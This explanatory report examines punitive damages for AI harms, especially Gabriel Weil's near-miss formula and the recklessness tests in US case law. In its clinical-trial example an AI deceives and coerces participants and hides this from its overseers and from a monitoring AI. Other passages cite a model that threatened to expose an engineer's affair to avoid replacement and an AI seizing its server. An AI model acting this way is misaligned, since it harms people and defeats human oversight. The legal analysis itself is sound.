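# Punitive damages for harm done by AI systems: the doctrinal obstacles, and whether courts could attribute intent to an AI

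## What are punitive damages, and who decides on them?

Punitive damages are money a court orders a defendant to pay on top of compensation, to punish the defendant and warn others. France, Germany and other countries with civil codes do not award them. American courts have awarded them since the 1780s, normally against defendants who meant harm or went ahead despite a serious risk.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro, has proposed that courts use punitive damages in a new way, to make AI companies pay for the risk of catastrophes so large that nobody could collect compensation afterwards. He would allow this even where no human at the company was malicious or reckless. The obstacles to his proposal are rules that judges developed in cases about drunk captains, cheating business partners and violent policemen, so this report explains those rules first.

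### Torts and compensation

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. In Daniel Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil's examples were car accidents, a punch in the face, a keyed car, medical malpractice and dangerous products. The injured person, called the plaintiff, brings the case, and the defendant stands to lose money.

Most tort law is common law, meaning that judges made it one decision at a time. Judges can still change it, and a legislature can override them by statute. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for AI developers and policymakers, notes that tort law varies considerably between jurisdictions, including between American states. Many of the rules described below are therefore common in the United States but have exceptions.

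The usual remedy is compensatory damages, which pay the plaintiff enough to be, in theory, as well off as if the injury had never happened. The prospect of paying them also gives people a reason to be careful, as when a driver slows down to avoid hitting a pedestrian. Weil wants AI companies to have the same incentive, but it fails for the very largest harms. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, published in Noema, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Any judgment on that scale would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be one million or two.

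### The ladder of fault

Whether a defendant pays compensation and whether a jury may add a punishment both depend on how blameworthy the defendant was. Suppose a dog gets out of a yard and bites a jogger, and the bite costs her $10,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

Many American states make a dog's owner pay for a bite even if the fence was sound and the gate was latched. This is strict liability, which means liability for harm without proof of negligence. Wild animals and dynamite are older common-law examples, and Weil would put frontier AI systems in the same class. An owner who forgets to latch the gate is negligent, because he has failed to take the care a reasonable person would take, even if it never occurred to him that the dog might get out.

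Suppose instead that the latch has been broken for a month, that the dog has already bitten two people, and that a new latch costs ten dollars. The owner knows this and leaves the dog in the yard anyway. He is now reckless, because he has gone ahead despite a serious risk that he knows of, or that is obvious from facts he knows, when the burden of avoiding it is small compared with the risk. Courts disagree about the details of this test, which matter a good deal for AI companies. The owner acts with malice, the highest level of fault, if he has quarrelled with the jogger, sees her coming and opens the gate.

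Her compensation is $10,000 in each case because the bite is the same, but with the broken latch, unlike the forgotten one, a jury may add punitive damages. Merely negligent behaviour is generally not enough for punitive damages, according to the LSU Law Center's *Punitive Damages*, although some courts accept "gross" negligence. CALI's casebook chapter *Punitive Damages* includes a real case involving more serious misconduct. Jeffrey Kemezy accused a policeman, who was moonlighting as a security guard at a bowling alley in Muncie, Indiana, of beating him wantonly with a nightstick. The jury awarded Kemezy $10,000 in compensation and $20,000 in punitive damages.

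The fault a plaintiff must prove to win the case is separate from the fault she must prove to get punitive damages. The jogger can sue under strict liability and collect her $10,000 without proving that the owner was careless. To get punitive damages as well, she must prove that his conduct was worse than careless. In a 1989 case against General Motors, Hawaii's highest court allowed punitive damages in strict liability claims over defective products, provided the plaintiff also proves aggravated conduct. So making AI companies strictly liable, which Weil also favours, would not by itself make them liable for punitive damages.

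### What the extra money is for

Modern punitive damages date back at least to two English cases from 1763, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008). In one, a jury made a Secretary of State pay £4,000 for an unlawful search of John Wilkes's papers. In the other, a jury awarded £300 against a government officer, though £20 might have covered the personal injury. Some early awards may also have compensated for insult and distress, which compensatory damages then largely ignored, though scholars dispute that. American courts later broadened compensatory damages and came to treat punitive damages as separate.

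By consensus, punitive damages today have two purposes, retribution and deterrence. Retribution makes the defendant suffer, deservedly, for outrageous conduct, while deterrence discourages the defendant and others in a similar position from acting that way in future. Judges routinely tell juries about both. Canadian law adds public condemnation, or denunciation, as the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *Whiten v. Pilot Ins*. Blakeney (2002), a lawyer writing for the insurance trade, quotes the court's description of it as "the means by which the jury or judge expresses its outrage". The case concerned an insurer's bad faith over a fire claim. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Appeals Heard*, the jury assessed the fire loss at $287,300 and punitive damages at $1 million, which an appeal court cut to $100,000. The Supreme Court restored the $1 million award.

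The appeals court in Kemezy's case called the formula "punish and deter" cryptic, because deterrence is one of the purposes of punishment. But the distinction matters when the defendant has done nothing very wicked, since there may still be reason to deter the conduct but little reason to punish it.

Retribution makes sense only against somebody who deserves it. The owner who forgot the latch made an ordinary mistake, and he does not deserve punishment just because the bite was severe. Deterrence depends on whether he faced the full cost of the risk when he decided how careful to be. If his dog bites four joggers, causing $10,000 of harm to each, and only one of them traces him, he has caused $40,000 of harm but pays $10,000. A court could make him pay the full cost by adding $30,000 in punitive damages, and it would not need to consider what he knew or intended to calculate that amount.

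Sharkey (2003), in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, draws much the same contrast, linking retribution to harm to the individual plaintiff and deterrence to harm to society at large. Weil's proposal belongs on the deterrence side, with disasters that nobody could sue over taking the place of the untraced bites in the example. A defender of the traditional rule can answer that a payment calculated this way is a price or a tax, and that calling it punishment stigmatizes someone who has done nothing to deserve it. That seems a fair objection to calling the payment punishment, but it is less obviously a reason not to require the payment.

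Courts already accept some of the deterrence reasoning. In *Exxon* the justices noted that heavier awards have seemed justifiable where wrongdoing is hard to detect, or where compensation is so small that few victims would bother to sue. But these considerations affect how much a defendant should pay once he has qualified for punishment, and the test for that is retributive at its core. For decades the standard version came from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics whose texts courts often adopt. It required "some element of outrage similar to that usually found in crime". An economist's case for making a merely careless company pay extra therefore fails before anyone has weighed its merits.

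### State law, judge, jury

Each state sets its own standard through court decisions or statutes. When the Supreme Court surveyed them in 2008, Nebraska barred punitive damages, four other states allowed them only where a statute said so, and Connecticut courts limited them to the cost of bringing the lawsuit. Many legislatures had also capped the amount. England is stricter than most US states, allowing punitive damages only for abuses by government servants, for wrongs from which the defendant expected to profit even after paying compensation, and where a statute authorizes them.

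The American Law Institute's newest formulation is in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026), a volume on remedies that its members approved in May 2026. The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court had already adopted the punitive damages section from a draft in *Guieb v. Guieb* (2025). A plaintiff there must first establish a tort, then prove that the defendant intended harm, recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of it, "or otherwise acted in an outrageous or malicious manner". According to the American Law Institute's *Supreme Court of Hawai’i Adopts Draft § 39 of the Restatement* (2025), the judges welcomed the last phrase because outrageous conduct causes a social loss even when the defendant acted without intent or recklessness. Still, a company that took ordinary care would be hard to describe as outrageous.

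Within a state's rules, judges settle questions of law and juries settle questions of fact. The judge states the standard for awarding punitive damages and decides whether the plaintiff has enough evidence to go before a jury. If so, the jury decides whether the defendant's conduct met it and how much the defendant should pay.

In *Guieb*, the trial judge refused to let the jury consider punitive damages, and the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court held that this was an error. Two brothers, Roland and Robert Guieb, ran a chain of muffler shops in Hawaii through a company they owned together. Robert cancelled the company's lease on its King Street shop, and a firm he alone owned took the shop over. Robert said he was cutting costs, and Roland said his brother was stealing the most profitable branch. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided Robert's state of mind, because a reasonable juror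 could have inferred from the loss of the shop, and from his treatment of staff, salary and advertising costs, that he intended to harm Roland or recklessly disregarded the risk to him.

The jury in the *Exxon* trial decided punitive damages on a much larger scale. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had drunk at least five double vodkas ashore, according to witnesses, and had left the bridge two minutes before a difficult turn. Exxon admitted negligence, so compensation was never in doubt, and the trial judge split the remaining questions into phases. The jury first found both Hazelwood and Exxon reckless, then set compensation for the commercial fishermen at $287 million. It then turned to punishment, with instructions to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the size of the harm, the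 defendants' finances and any mitigating facts. It awarded punitive damages of $5,000 against Hazelwood and $5 billion against Exxon.

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to show that her version of events is more likely than not. Most states set a higher standard for punitive damages, "clear and convincing evidence", which a report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2003) explains as a high probability or a reasonable certainty. The Congressional Research Service's *Punitive Damages in Medical Malpractice Actions* likewise found that a majority of states used this standard in malpractice suits, while Colorado required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. If the jury in the jogger's case thinks it 60 per cent likely that the owner knew about the broken latch, in most states she gets her $10,000 but no punitive damages.

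After the verdict, judges review the sum. An appeals court cut the $5 billion award against Exxon to $2.5 billion. The Supreme Court then applied judge-made maritime law and cut it to $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages. Awards under state law also have to stay within limits that the Court draws from the Constitution. Review can also favour the plaintiff, as it did in a case before the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court (2026). Ramona Ricapor-Hall had smoked for sixty-six years and developed lung cancer. A jury found that decades of fraud by Philip Morris had helped keep her smoking, and awarded her $6 million in compensation and $8 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the compensation nearly in half because the jury also found her partly at fault. *Hawaii Supreme Court Reinstates Full Verdict For Smoker With Lung Cancer* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the justices reversed that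 cut and let the $8 million stand.

The justices in *Exxon* were troubled by how widely juries differ. They cited a study of state trials in which the median punitive award was 0.62 times the compensation but the mean was 2.9 times, which implies a small number of enormous verdicts. Two Alabama juries had heard strikingly similar cases, and one awarded $4 million in punitive damages while the other awarded none. When Filan asked Weil whether juries could be trusted with his scheme, Weil replied that they need not be accurate. A company responds to the liability it expects, so errors do little damage as long as awards are not consistently too high or too low. That is a reasonable argument about deterrence, at least for a company rich enough to survive an unusually large verdict. But it does little to answer the U.S. Supreme Court's concern that defendants who behave alike should be punished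 alike.

Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits the availability of punitive damages. This leaves two questions. The first is whether courts could award punitive damages against an AI company in which no human had a guilty mind, either under the current rules or after judges or legislators changed them. The second is whether the AI system's own state of mind could count as the guilty mind. The second question wouldn't arise in the jogger's case, because the jury hears evidence only about what the owner knew, even though the dog may well have meant to bite her.

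## How would damages for an unrealised catastrophe be calculated?

A court willing to award punitive damages without requiring a guilty mind would still have to set an amount, even though the disaster it wanted to deter had not happened. Weil proposes basing the amount on the risk. Suppose an AI system does some modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. In the resulting lawsuit, called a near-miss case, the people harmed would collect their compensation plus a share of what the catastrophe would have cost multiplied by its probability.

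The idea dates from a January 2024 draft, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The Oregon Law Review is due to publish the article in 2027 under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap: Strict Liability and Punitive Damages for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale and disagrees with much of the article, cites the newer manuscript in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mostly on ordinary liability. The manuscript argues, for example, that victims will struggle to prove that a skipped safety test caused their injury, and that product liability does not reach systems a company never sells. Weil's framework still included punitive damages for uninsurable risk in a talk that Harvard College (2026) listed for 27 February. The formula discussed here comes from a post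 that accompanied the 2024 draft.

### Why compensation fails for the largest risks

Ramakrishnan uses an example to show why the prospect of damages beyond a company's assets does not deter it. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in property damage, while the other carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion and is considerably more profitable. The expected harm is $10 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second, but the developer faces the same 1 per cent chance of losing all its assets. Strict liability therefore leaves it with a financial incentive to choose the more dangerous release.

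In his interview with Filan, Weil described a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Filan mentioned that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that figure, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. The gamble therefore has an expected cost to humanity of $80 billion, excluding future generations, and an expected gain of $50 billion. A company worth $1 trillion would put its own expected loss at $1 million.

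Weil counts extinction as uninsurable, along with any disruption so severe that courts stop working and any damage too large for the company and its insurers to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats it as obvious that literally existential risks are commercially uninsurable. The threshold for smaller harms is less clear. Weil told Filan that current policies cover at most around $10 billion, roughly a thousand deaths, whereas his 2024 draft set the threshold at $1 trillion. He suggested that courts start with a low threshold and let companies prove that they can insure against more. If a developer could buy $100 billion of cover, it would pay compensatory damages for harms below that amount, and only the risk of larger ones would count towards punitive damages.

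### Polinsky and Shavell's rule

Economists already had a rule for punitive damages that does not depend on how wicked the defendant was. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998) that total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the defendant is held liable for it. Filan raised this paper with Weil.

If a dog bites four joggers, causing each $10,000 in harm, and only one traces the owner, the probability of liability for each bite is 1 in 4. Under the rule, total damages are $10,000 ÷ 1/4, or $40,000, of which $30,000 is punitive.

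The dog's owner could pay for all four bites, and escapes most of the bill only because three joggers cannot trace him. In the catastrophe Weil considers, everybody might know which company was responsible, but nobody could collect. Polinsky and Shavell's rule gives no usable answer here, because it would mean dividing by a zero probability of payment. There would also be no lawsuit in which to award the damages. Weil would therefore award them in other lawsuits, over harms small enough to pay for.

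### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the punitive award for a single plaintiff as

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive award.
- N is the total expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, meaning the size of each possible catastrophe times its probability, added together.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
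- CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury. It measures how far precautions against the injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.
- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, the elasticity is 0.2. The first fraction divides N among the plaintiffs according to the size of their injuries, and the second increases the share of those whose injuries were more closely related to the possible catastrophe.

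The awards should add up to N, and they do if everyone who was hurt sues and wins, so that the plaintiffs' compensation adds up to CT, and if the average elasticity is weighted by the size of each loss. Suppose N is $9 million. Ann lost $200,000 and her injury has an elasticity of 1, while Ben lost $100,000 and his has an elasticity of 0.4. Ann's injury counts double because her loss is twice as large, so the average is 0.8. Her award is $9 million × 2/3 × 1/0.8, or $7.5 million, and his is $9 million × 1/3 × 0.4/0.8, or $1.5 million. With a simple average of 0.7, the two awards would total about $10.3 million, which is more than N. If Ben never sues, the company pays only $7.5 million, and the court also needs something like Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier.

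### The clinical trial

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When it has trouble recruiting participants honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part instead of reporting the problem. It hides its conduct from its human overseers and from a weaker, more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

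The system was clearly not doing what its deployers wanted, but it revealed this in a way that hurt a limited number of people. Perhaps its only goal was to finish the trial. Weil argues that its deployers probably could not have been confident of that beforehand. A system with broader goals might have waited for a better opportunity.

Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives an example in which 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, so the expected cost, N, is $2 billion. Because each participant suffered a hundredth of the harm and the elasticities are the same for all of them, each receives $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensation. That ratio would also have to survive constitutional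 review.

These figures count the whole $1 trillion, although the company would also lose its own assets in the catastrophe. If those assets were worth $100 billion, $900 billion would be uncollectible and N would be $1.8 billion.

### Expected harm or actual harm?

Weil defines CT as the total *expected* compensable harm. But he later writes that estimating it really means finding out how much compensable harm the system "has actually done", since the developer will presumably withdraw a system that has revealed its misalignment. The $20 million award uses the actual harm, $10 million, as CT.

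Suppose that before deployment there was a 10 per cent chance of the trial going wrong in this way, and that nobody would have expected any other compensable harm. The company then had a 90 per cent chance of paying nothing for taking a $2 billion risk, because nobody would sue, and a 10 per cent chance of paying $2 billion. Its expected payment was therefore a tenth of N, or $200 million. Weil's stated goal is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, and on these numbers the award would have to be ten times larger to achieve that.

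Using expected harm corrects the error by making CT 10 per cent of $10 million, or $1 million. Each participant then receives $2 billion × ($100,000 ÷ $1 million), which is $200 million, and the group receives $20 billion. A 10 per cent chance of paying $20 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion, as it should. But each participant's award is 2,000 times their $100,000 compensation.

For a product that millions of people use and that often fails in small ways, the two versions may give similar amounts, because the product's actual harm will be close to its expected harm. They differ most for rare failures. If courts use actual harm, the company's expected punitive damages are N multiplied by the probability that at least one near miss leads to a lawsuit. Weil told Filan that his scheme needs a high probability of one near-miss case for a given system before the catastrophe, and this is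 true of the simpler version.

In theory, the expected-harm version can be applied to rarer near misses, but the awards grow as near misses become less likely. If the trial had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the company would owe the participants $200 billion. At 0.2 per cent, the same chance as the catastrophe itself, it would owe them $1 trillion, which would be as uncollectable as damages for the catastrophe. The jury would also have to estimate two prior probabilities instead of one. Expected harm is still the better reading of the formula, since it is the only one that meets Weil's goal, but it is workable only where near misses are much more likely than catastrophes.

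### Putting a number on N

N is the hardest term to estimate. Weil defines it as what a reasonable person would have estimated when the company trained or deployed the system, given the information the company had or should have had. He proposes that experts build the estimate from model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do and tends to do. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the system is capable of following it, and another would estimate the probability that it would do so if it could. If those were 20 per cent and 1 per cent, the product would be the 0.2 per cent in the clinical trial. Adding the products for all the routes tested gives a lower bound, because there may be routes nobody thought of.

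A tenfold disagreement about either probability becomes a tenfold disagreement about the award, and experts on AI risk disagree by far more than that. Weil expects the two sides to bring rival experts, as they do in other trials, and juries to choose a figure within the range a reasonable person might have reached. He adds that every programme to reduce AI risk rests on some estimate of the risk, and that regulators must also know which precautions to require. This is only partly convincing, because a jury applying the formula needs a specific number, whereas a regulator who orders a safety test only has to believe that the risk justifies the cost of the test, which may be true whether the risk is 0.02 per cent or 2 per cent.

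Weil also argues that juries know more than regulators, because by the time of a trial the system has failed and they can see how. His definition of N limits this advantage. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he writes that the failure may help experts choose which routes to examine but should not change the routes' probabilities, since the company did not know about the failure when it deployed the system. Speaking with Filan, he allowed some updating based on what the failure reveals about what the company should have known. Either way, the jury has to estimate the risk as it looked before the accident while hearing evidence from people the accident injured.

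The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a stricter formula, "foom liability", to limit the discretion of judges and juries. It lists features of a scenario in which AI kills everyone, and raises punitive damages by a fixed rule for each feature present in the actual harm. Weil objected that the rule was arbitrary, and that many of the features are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system was, say, partly self-improving. He would welcome a formula with terms that are easier to estimate, and thought a legislature could write one into a statute, but did not think anyone had one yet.

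### Missing and misleading near misses

Filan worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, leaving no moderate harm to sue over. Weil replied that even a capable system may have narrow goals, as in the clinical trial, or may try to take over and fail. It might scam people online to gather resources and seize control of its server before somebody shuts it down. He added that expecting to pay damages is what deters companies, so a company could be careful enough never to face such a case.

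Weil accepts that his scheme leaves a gap. If developers and their insurers can be confident that near-miss cases will not arise, they may rationally take too much risk, and he would use other policies in that situation. He doubts that it is likely, but the value of the whole scheme depends on how often near misses precede catastrophes, and he does not estimate this.

A company might also prevent the small harms without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, it could train its system never to deceive trial participants without correcting whatever tendency made the system deceive them. Weil calls this a Goodhart problem, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He replies in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the formula should put heavy weight on elasticity. Punitive damages would be available only to the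 extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk.

The formula does not quite do this, because it compares each elasticity only with the average. Suppose a system causes no compensable harm except billing errors, and preventing them would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so that EP and EA are both 0.01. The ratio is still 1, and the customers with wrong bills would share the whole of N. Weil would have to choose between two results. A court could refuse to award punitive damages for billing errors, as Weil's reply implies it should, but then a company could avoid paying for N by suppressing every failure that reveals more about the danger. Or the court could apply the formula as written, and the company would still pay, but through lawsuits that have almost nothing to do with the danger.

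Weil claims that a company which reduces small harms without reducing N would not reduce its expected punitive damages unless it eliminated the small harms altogether. Whether this is true also depends on the meaning of CT. It is true if CT is expected harm, because halving the chance of a near miss doubles the award. If CT is actual harm, halving that chance halves the company's expected punitive damages, so it can save money by suppressing the warning signs.

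### Insolvency

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives companies poor incentives when they face harms larger than their assets. His argument is about strict liability in general, not Weil's formula, but another of his examples shows what the formula could add. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose one of three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

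| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Developer's own expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability with compensation alone, the developer chooses the basic programme because it costs $60 million, including the developer's own expected loss. The comprehensive programme would cost it $205 million, even though it would spare everyone else $1.8 billion of expected harm. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because a careful developer then has some chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care, and so of keeping its assets. Because the developer could lose so much, even a modest improvement in that chance is worth paying for.

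Weil's formula would also make the comprehensive programme the cheapest, provided the developer expected to pay the whole of N through near-miss cases. But the developer would have to pay those awards from the same $5 billion. Under the basic programme N is $2 billion, so the award exceeds the developer's assets if a near miss is less than 40 per cent likely. Insolvency then caps the punitive award just as it caps compensation for the catastrophe.

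Weil proposes that legislatures require liability insurance that scales with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it convinced an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself. This would involve a more cautious decision-maker and help pay moderate awards. It would not fully cover the $20 billion award in the clinical trial if policies are still capped at around $10 billion.

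Others would involve the government instead. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends capped strict liability, modelled on nuclear power, and argues that the cap makes little difference because a company's solvency limits its liability anyway. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) questions whether courts will find small harms reliably correlated with uninsurable ones, and predicts that Weil's awards would send companies "a very oblique and noisy signal". It proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on their risk. Weil rejects the nuclear model because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He also doubts that anyone can assess a system's risk well enough before deployment to tax it. A premium would still have advantages over his scheme,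 because the government could collect it without waiting for a near miss and before the developer became insolvent. The government would have to estimate N without seeing how the system fails, but Weil's juries are supposed to disregard most of that knowledge too.

Any of these schemes would rely on safety tests, most of which developers run themselves. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for risks, particularly where no regulator requires them to look. Weil's definition of N weakens this incentive because it includes information that the company should have had. But if the company never ran a test, the plaintiff would have to prove what it would have shown. A developer that ran the test and recorded a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe would have given the plaintiff both a figure for N and evidence that it knew about the risk.

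## Can an AI company be shown to have acted with malice or recklessness?

Under existing law, a plaintiff must show malice, recklessness or something close to them before a court has reason to estimate the N in Weil's formula. The plaintiff therefore has to prove first that the developer knew about a risk.

### The legal tests

Section 908 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts allows punitive damages for conduct that is outrageous because of an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Under section 500, defendants are reckless only if they know, or have reason to know, facts that would alert a reasonable person to a risk substantially greater than the risk that makes conduct negligent. A comment on section 500 adds that the harm must be substantially more probable than negligence requires. This probability requirement fits drunk driving better than AI catastrophes,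 which worry people mainly because of how much harm they could do.

The Restatement (Third) has a newer test for recklessness in section 2 of its volume on physical and emotional harm. The defendant must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone in his situation. The precaution he skipped must also be so slight a burden, compared with the magnitude of the risk, that skipping it demonstrates indifference. Magnitude depends on severity as well as probability, so ignoring a small chance of an enormous harm can be reckless.

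In California, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence under section 3294 of the Civil Code. Malice means an intent to injure, or "despicable conduct" carried on with a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, the California Supreme Court held that the defendant must have been aware of the *probable* dangerous consequences of his conduct.

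Florida's statute, section 768.72, allows punitive damages for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) quotes both definitions. Intentional misconduct requires actual knowledge that the conduct was wrongful and that injury was highly probable. Gross negligence requires conduct so reckless or careless that it amounted to "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights. In cases about defective cars, the Florida Supreme Court has required a disregard of human life "equivalent to manslaughter".

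Suppose the head of an AI company reads test results showing that a new model deceives its overseers, but does not consider what they imply. Under the Restatement (Third), she may be reckless, because she knew facts that made the danger obvious. In California, she probably did not act with malice, because she was not aware of the danger. In Florida, the parties would argue about whether "indifference" requires awareness.

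### Two fuel tanks

The best-known strict-liability case with punitive damages is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981. A Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, but the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

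The appeals court held that a conscious disregard of the probability of injury was enough for malice, even in a strict-liability case, and rejected Ford's argument that malice meant wanting to hurt somebody. Ford's own crash tests had shown that an impact at about 20 miles an hour could puncture the fuel tank. Several fixes would have cost a few dollars per car, and a package costing $15.30 would have protected the tank at well over 30 miles an hour. Managers knew the test results and put off the changes to save money. California later made such cases harder to win by adding the word "despicable" and the higher standard of proof in 1987.

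Maryland's highest court went further in the asbestos case *Owens-Illinois v. Zenobia* (1992). It held that to win punitive damages over a defective product, a plaintiff must prove that the manufacturer actually knew of the defect and deliberately disregarded the danger. Proving gross negligence, or that the manufacturer should have known, is not enough. But the court counted wilfully refusing to learn of the defect as actual knowledge.

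The Florida Supreme Court refused punitive damages in another fuel-tank case, *Chrysler Corp. v. Wolmer* (1986). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, recounts in a brief supporting Tesla that the court did so because Chrysler had tested the car, modified it and corrected some of its problems. Ford had also run tests, but they helped the plaintiffs because its managers had ignored the results.

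### Applying the test to an AI developer

We can return to the drug trial, with its 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and assume that the participants have to meet the Restatement (Third)'s test for recklessness.

It looks easy to prove that AI companies knew, at least in general terms, that their products could cause harm. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Developers also publish safety reports on individual models, and few manufacturers have ever disclosed so much about how their products might hurt people. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, for example, described a test in which the model, given evidence that an engineer was about to replace it, often threatened to reveal his affair.

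General knowledge of the danger may not be enough, though. Every carmaker knows that cars kill people, but that alone doesn't make selling them reckless. The participants would have a stronger case with a document showing that the developer knew *this* system tended to deceive people when honest methods failed, and that somebody had proposed a way to stop it. An earlier incident involving the same system would be stronger evidence still. A chief executive's remarks about human extinction might impress a jury, but a judge could reasonably say that they have little to do with how a drug trial recruits its patients.

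That raises a difficulty peculiar to near-miss cases, because the company might have been reckless about a catastrophe but only negligent about the trial. The Restatement (Third) refers to the risk of harm that the conduct created, without saying to whom, and Florida's statute refers to "persons exposed to such conduct". A plaintiff could therefore argue that she was one of the people the company endangered by deploying the system. The defendant would answer that the risk it disregarded was not the one that injured her. The Pinto case didn't raise this problem, because the fire that burned Grimshaw was exactly the danger the crash tests had revealed.

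Whether the risk counts as serious depends on which test the court uses. Under the older Restatement's comment, a 0.2 per cent chance looks too low, however great the potential harm. It also looks too low under California's requirement that the consequences be probable. The Restatement (Third) would let the jury consider the $2 billion of expected harm.

The cost of the precaution is a bigger obstacle for a plaintiff than either of these. Suppose that an AI system posed $2 billion of expected harm, and that more testing would have halved it by halving the chance of catastrophe. If the testing would have cost $5 million, a jury could easily find that skipping it showed indifference. If it would have cost $800 million, the company was negligent on an economist's definition, because the precaution cost less than the $1 billion of harm it would have prevented, but nobody could call the burden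 slight. If it would have cost $1.5 billion, the company was right to skip it, yet it still imposed the full $2 billion risk on others without paying for it. Weil's proposal is aimed largely at the last two cases, and a plaintiff who must prove recklessness will lose both.

She could argue instead that the right precaution was not to deploy the system at all. The burden would then be the profit the company would have given up. In Weil's example of the one-in-a-million gamble with the world, that was $50 billion, which isn't slight compared with the $80 billion of expected harm. Courts also usually ask whether the defendant carried out an activity carefully, and seldom whether it was worth undertaking.

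The plaintiff must then persuade the jury that the company was indifferent, and the company can cite its tests, delays and withheld releases in its defence. A developer that found deception in testing, postponed the release and retrained the model has behaved more like Chrysler than like Ford, whereas releasing on schedule after such a finding would give the plaintiff her best evidence. Most real cases will fall between these two, because the developer will have fixed some problems, left others alone and argued internally about whether the fixes were adequate.

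Some courts would resolve those cases in the company's favour. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, a federal appeals court applying Georgia law in a case against Ford ruled that a manufacturer that took steps to reduce a risk should not pay punitive damages merely because there is a "bona fide dispute" about whether it did enough. Under that rule, a large AI developer with a functioning safety team would rarely pay punitive damages. The rule sensibly keeps courts from punishing honest mistakes, but it also gives a company some incentive to take many cheap precautions and skip the expensive one that would have worked.

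### Does ignorance pay?

Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. This concern is stronger when punitive damages depend on what the company knew, because a damaging test result may then multiply the plaintiff's award as well as help her win. A company that never runs the test can truthfully say that it did not know. A company that runs the test but doesn't disclose the result is less safe, since the plaintiff's lawyers can demand its internal documents, but they still have to find the result themselves.

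The law partly addresses companies that avoid learning about a risk. Under the Restatement (Third), a defendant who knows facts that make a risk obvious meets the knowledge requirement for recklessness even if it declines to draw the conclusion, and Maryland treats a wilful refusal to know as knowledge. If a developer's last model deceived its testers, dropping the deception test for the next model would look like such a refusal. But these rules help only where the company already had grounds for suspicion. They do not cover dangers that nobody has thought to look for, which may matter most with a new technology.

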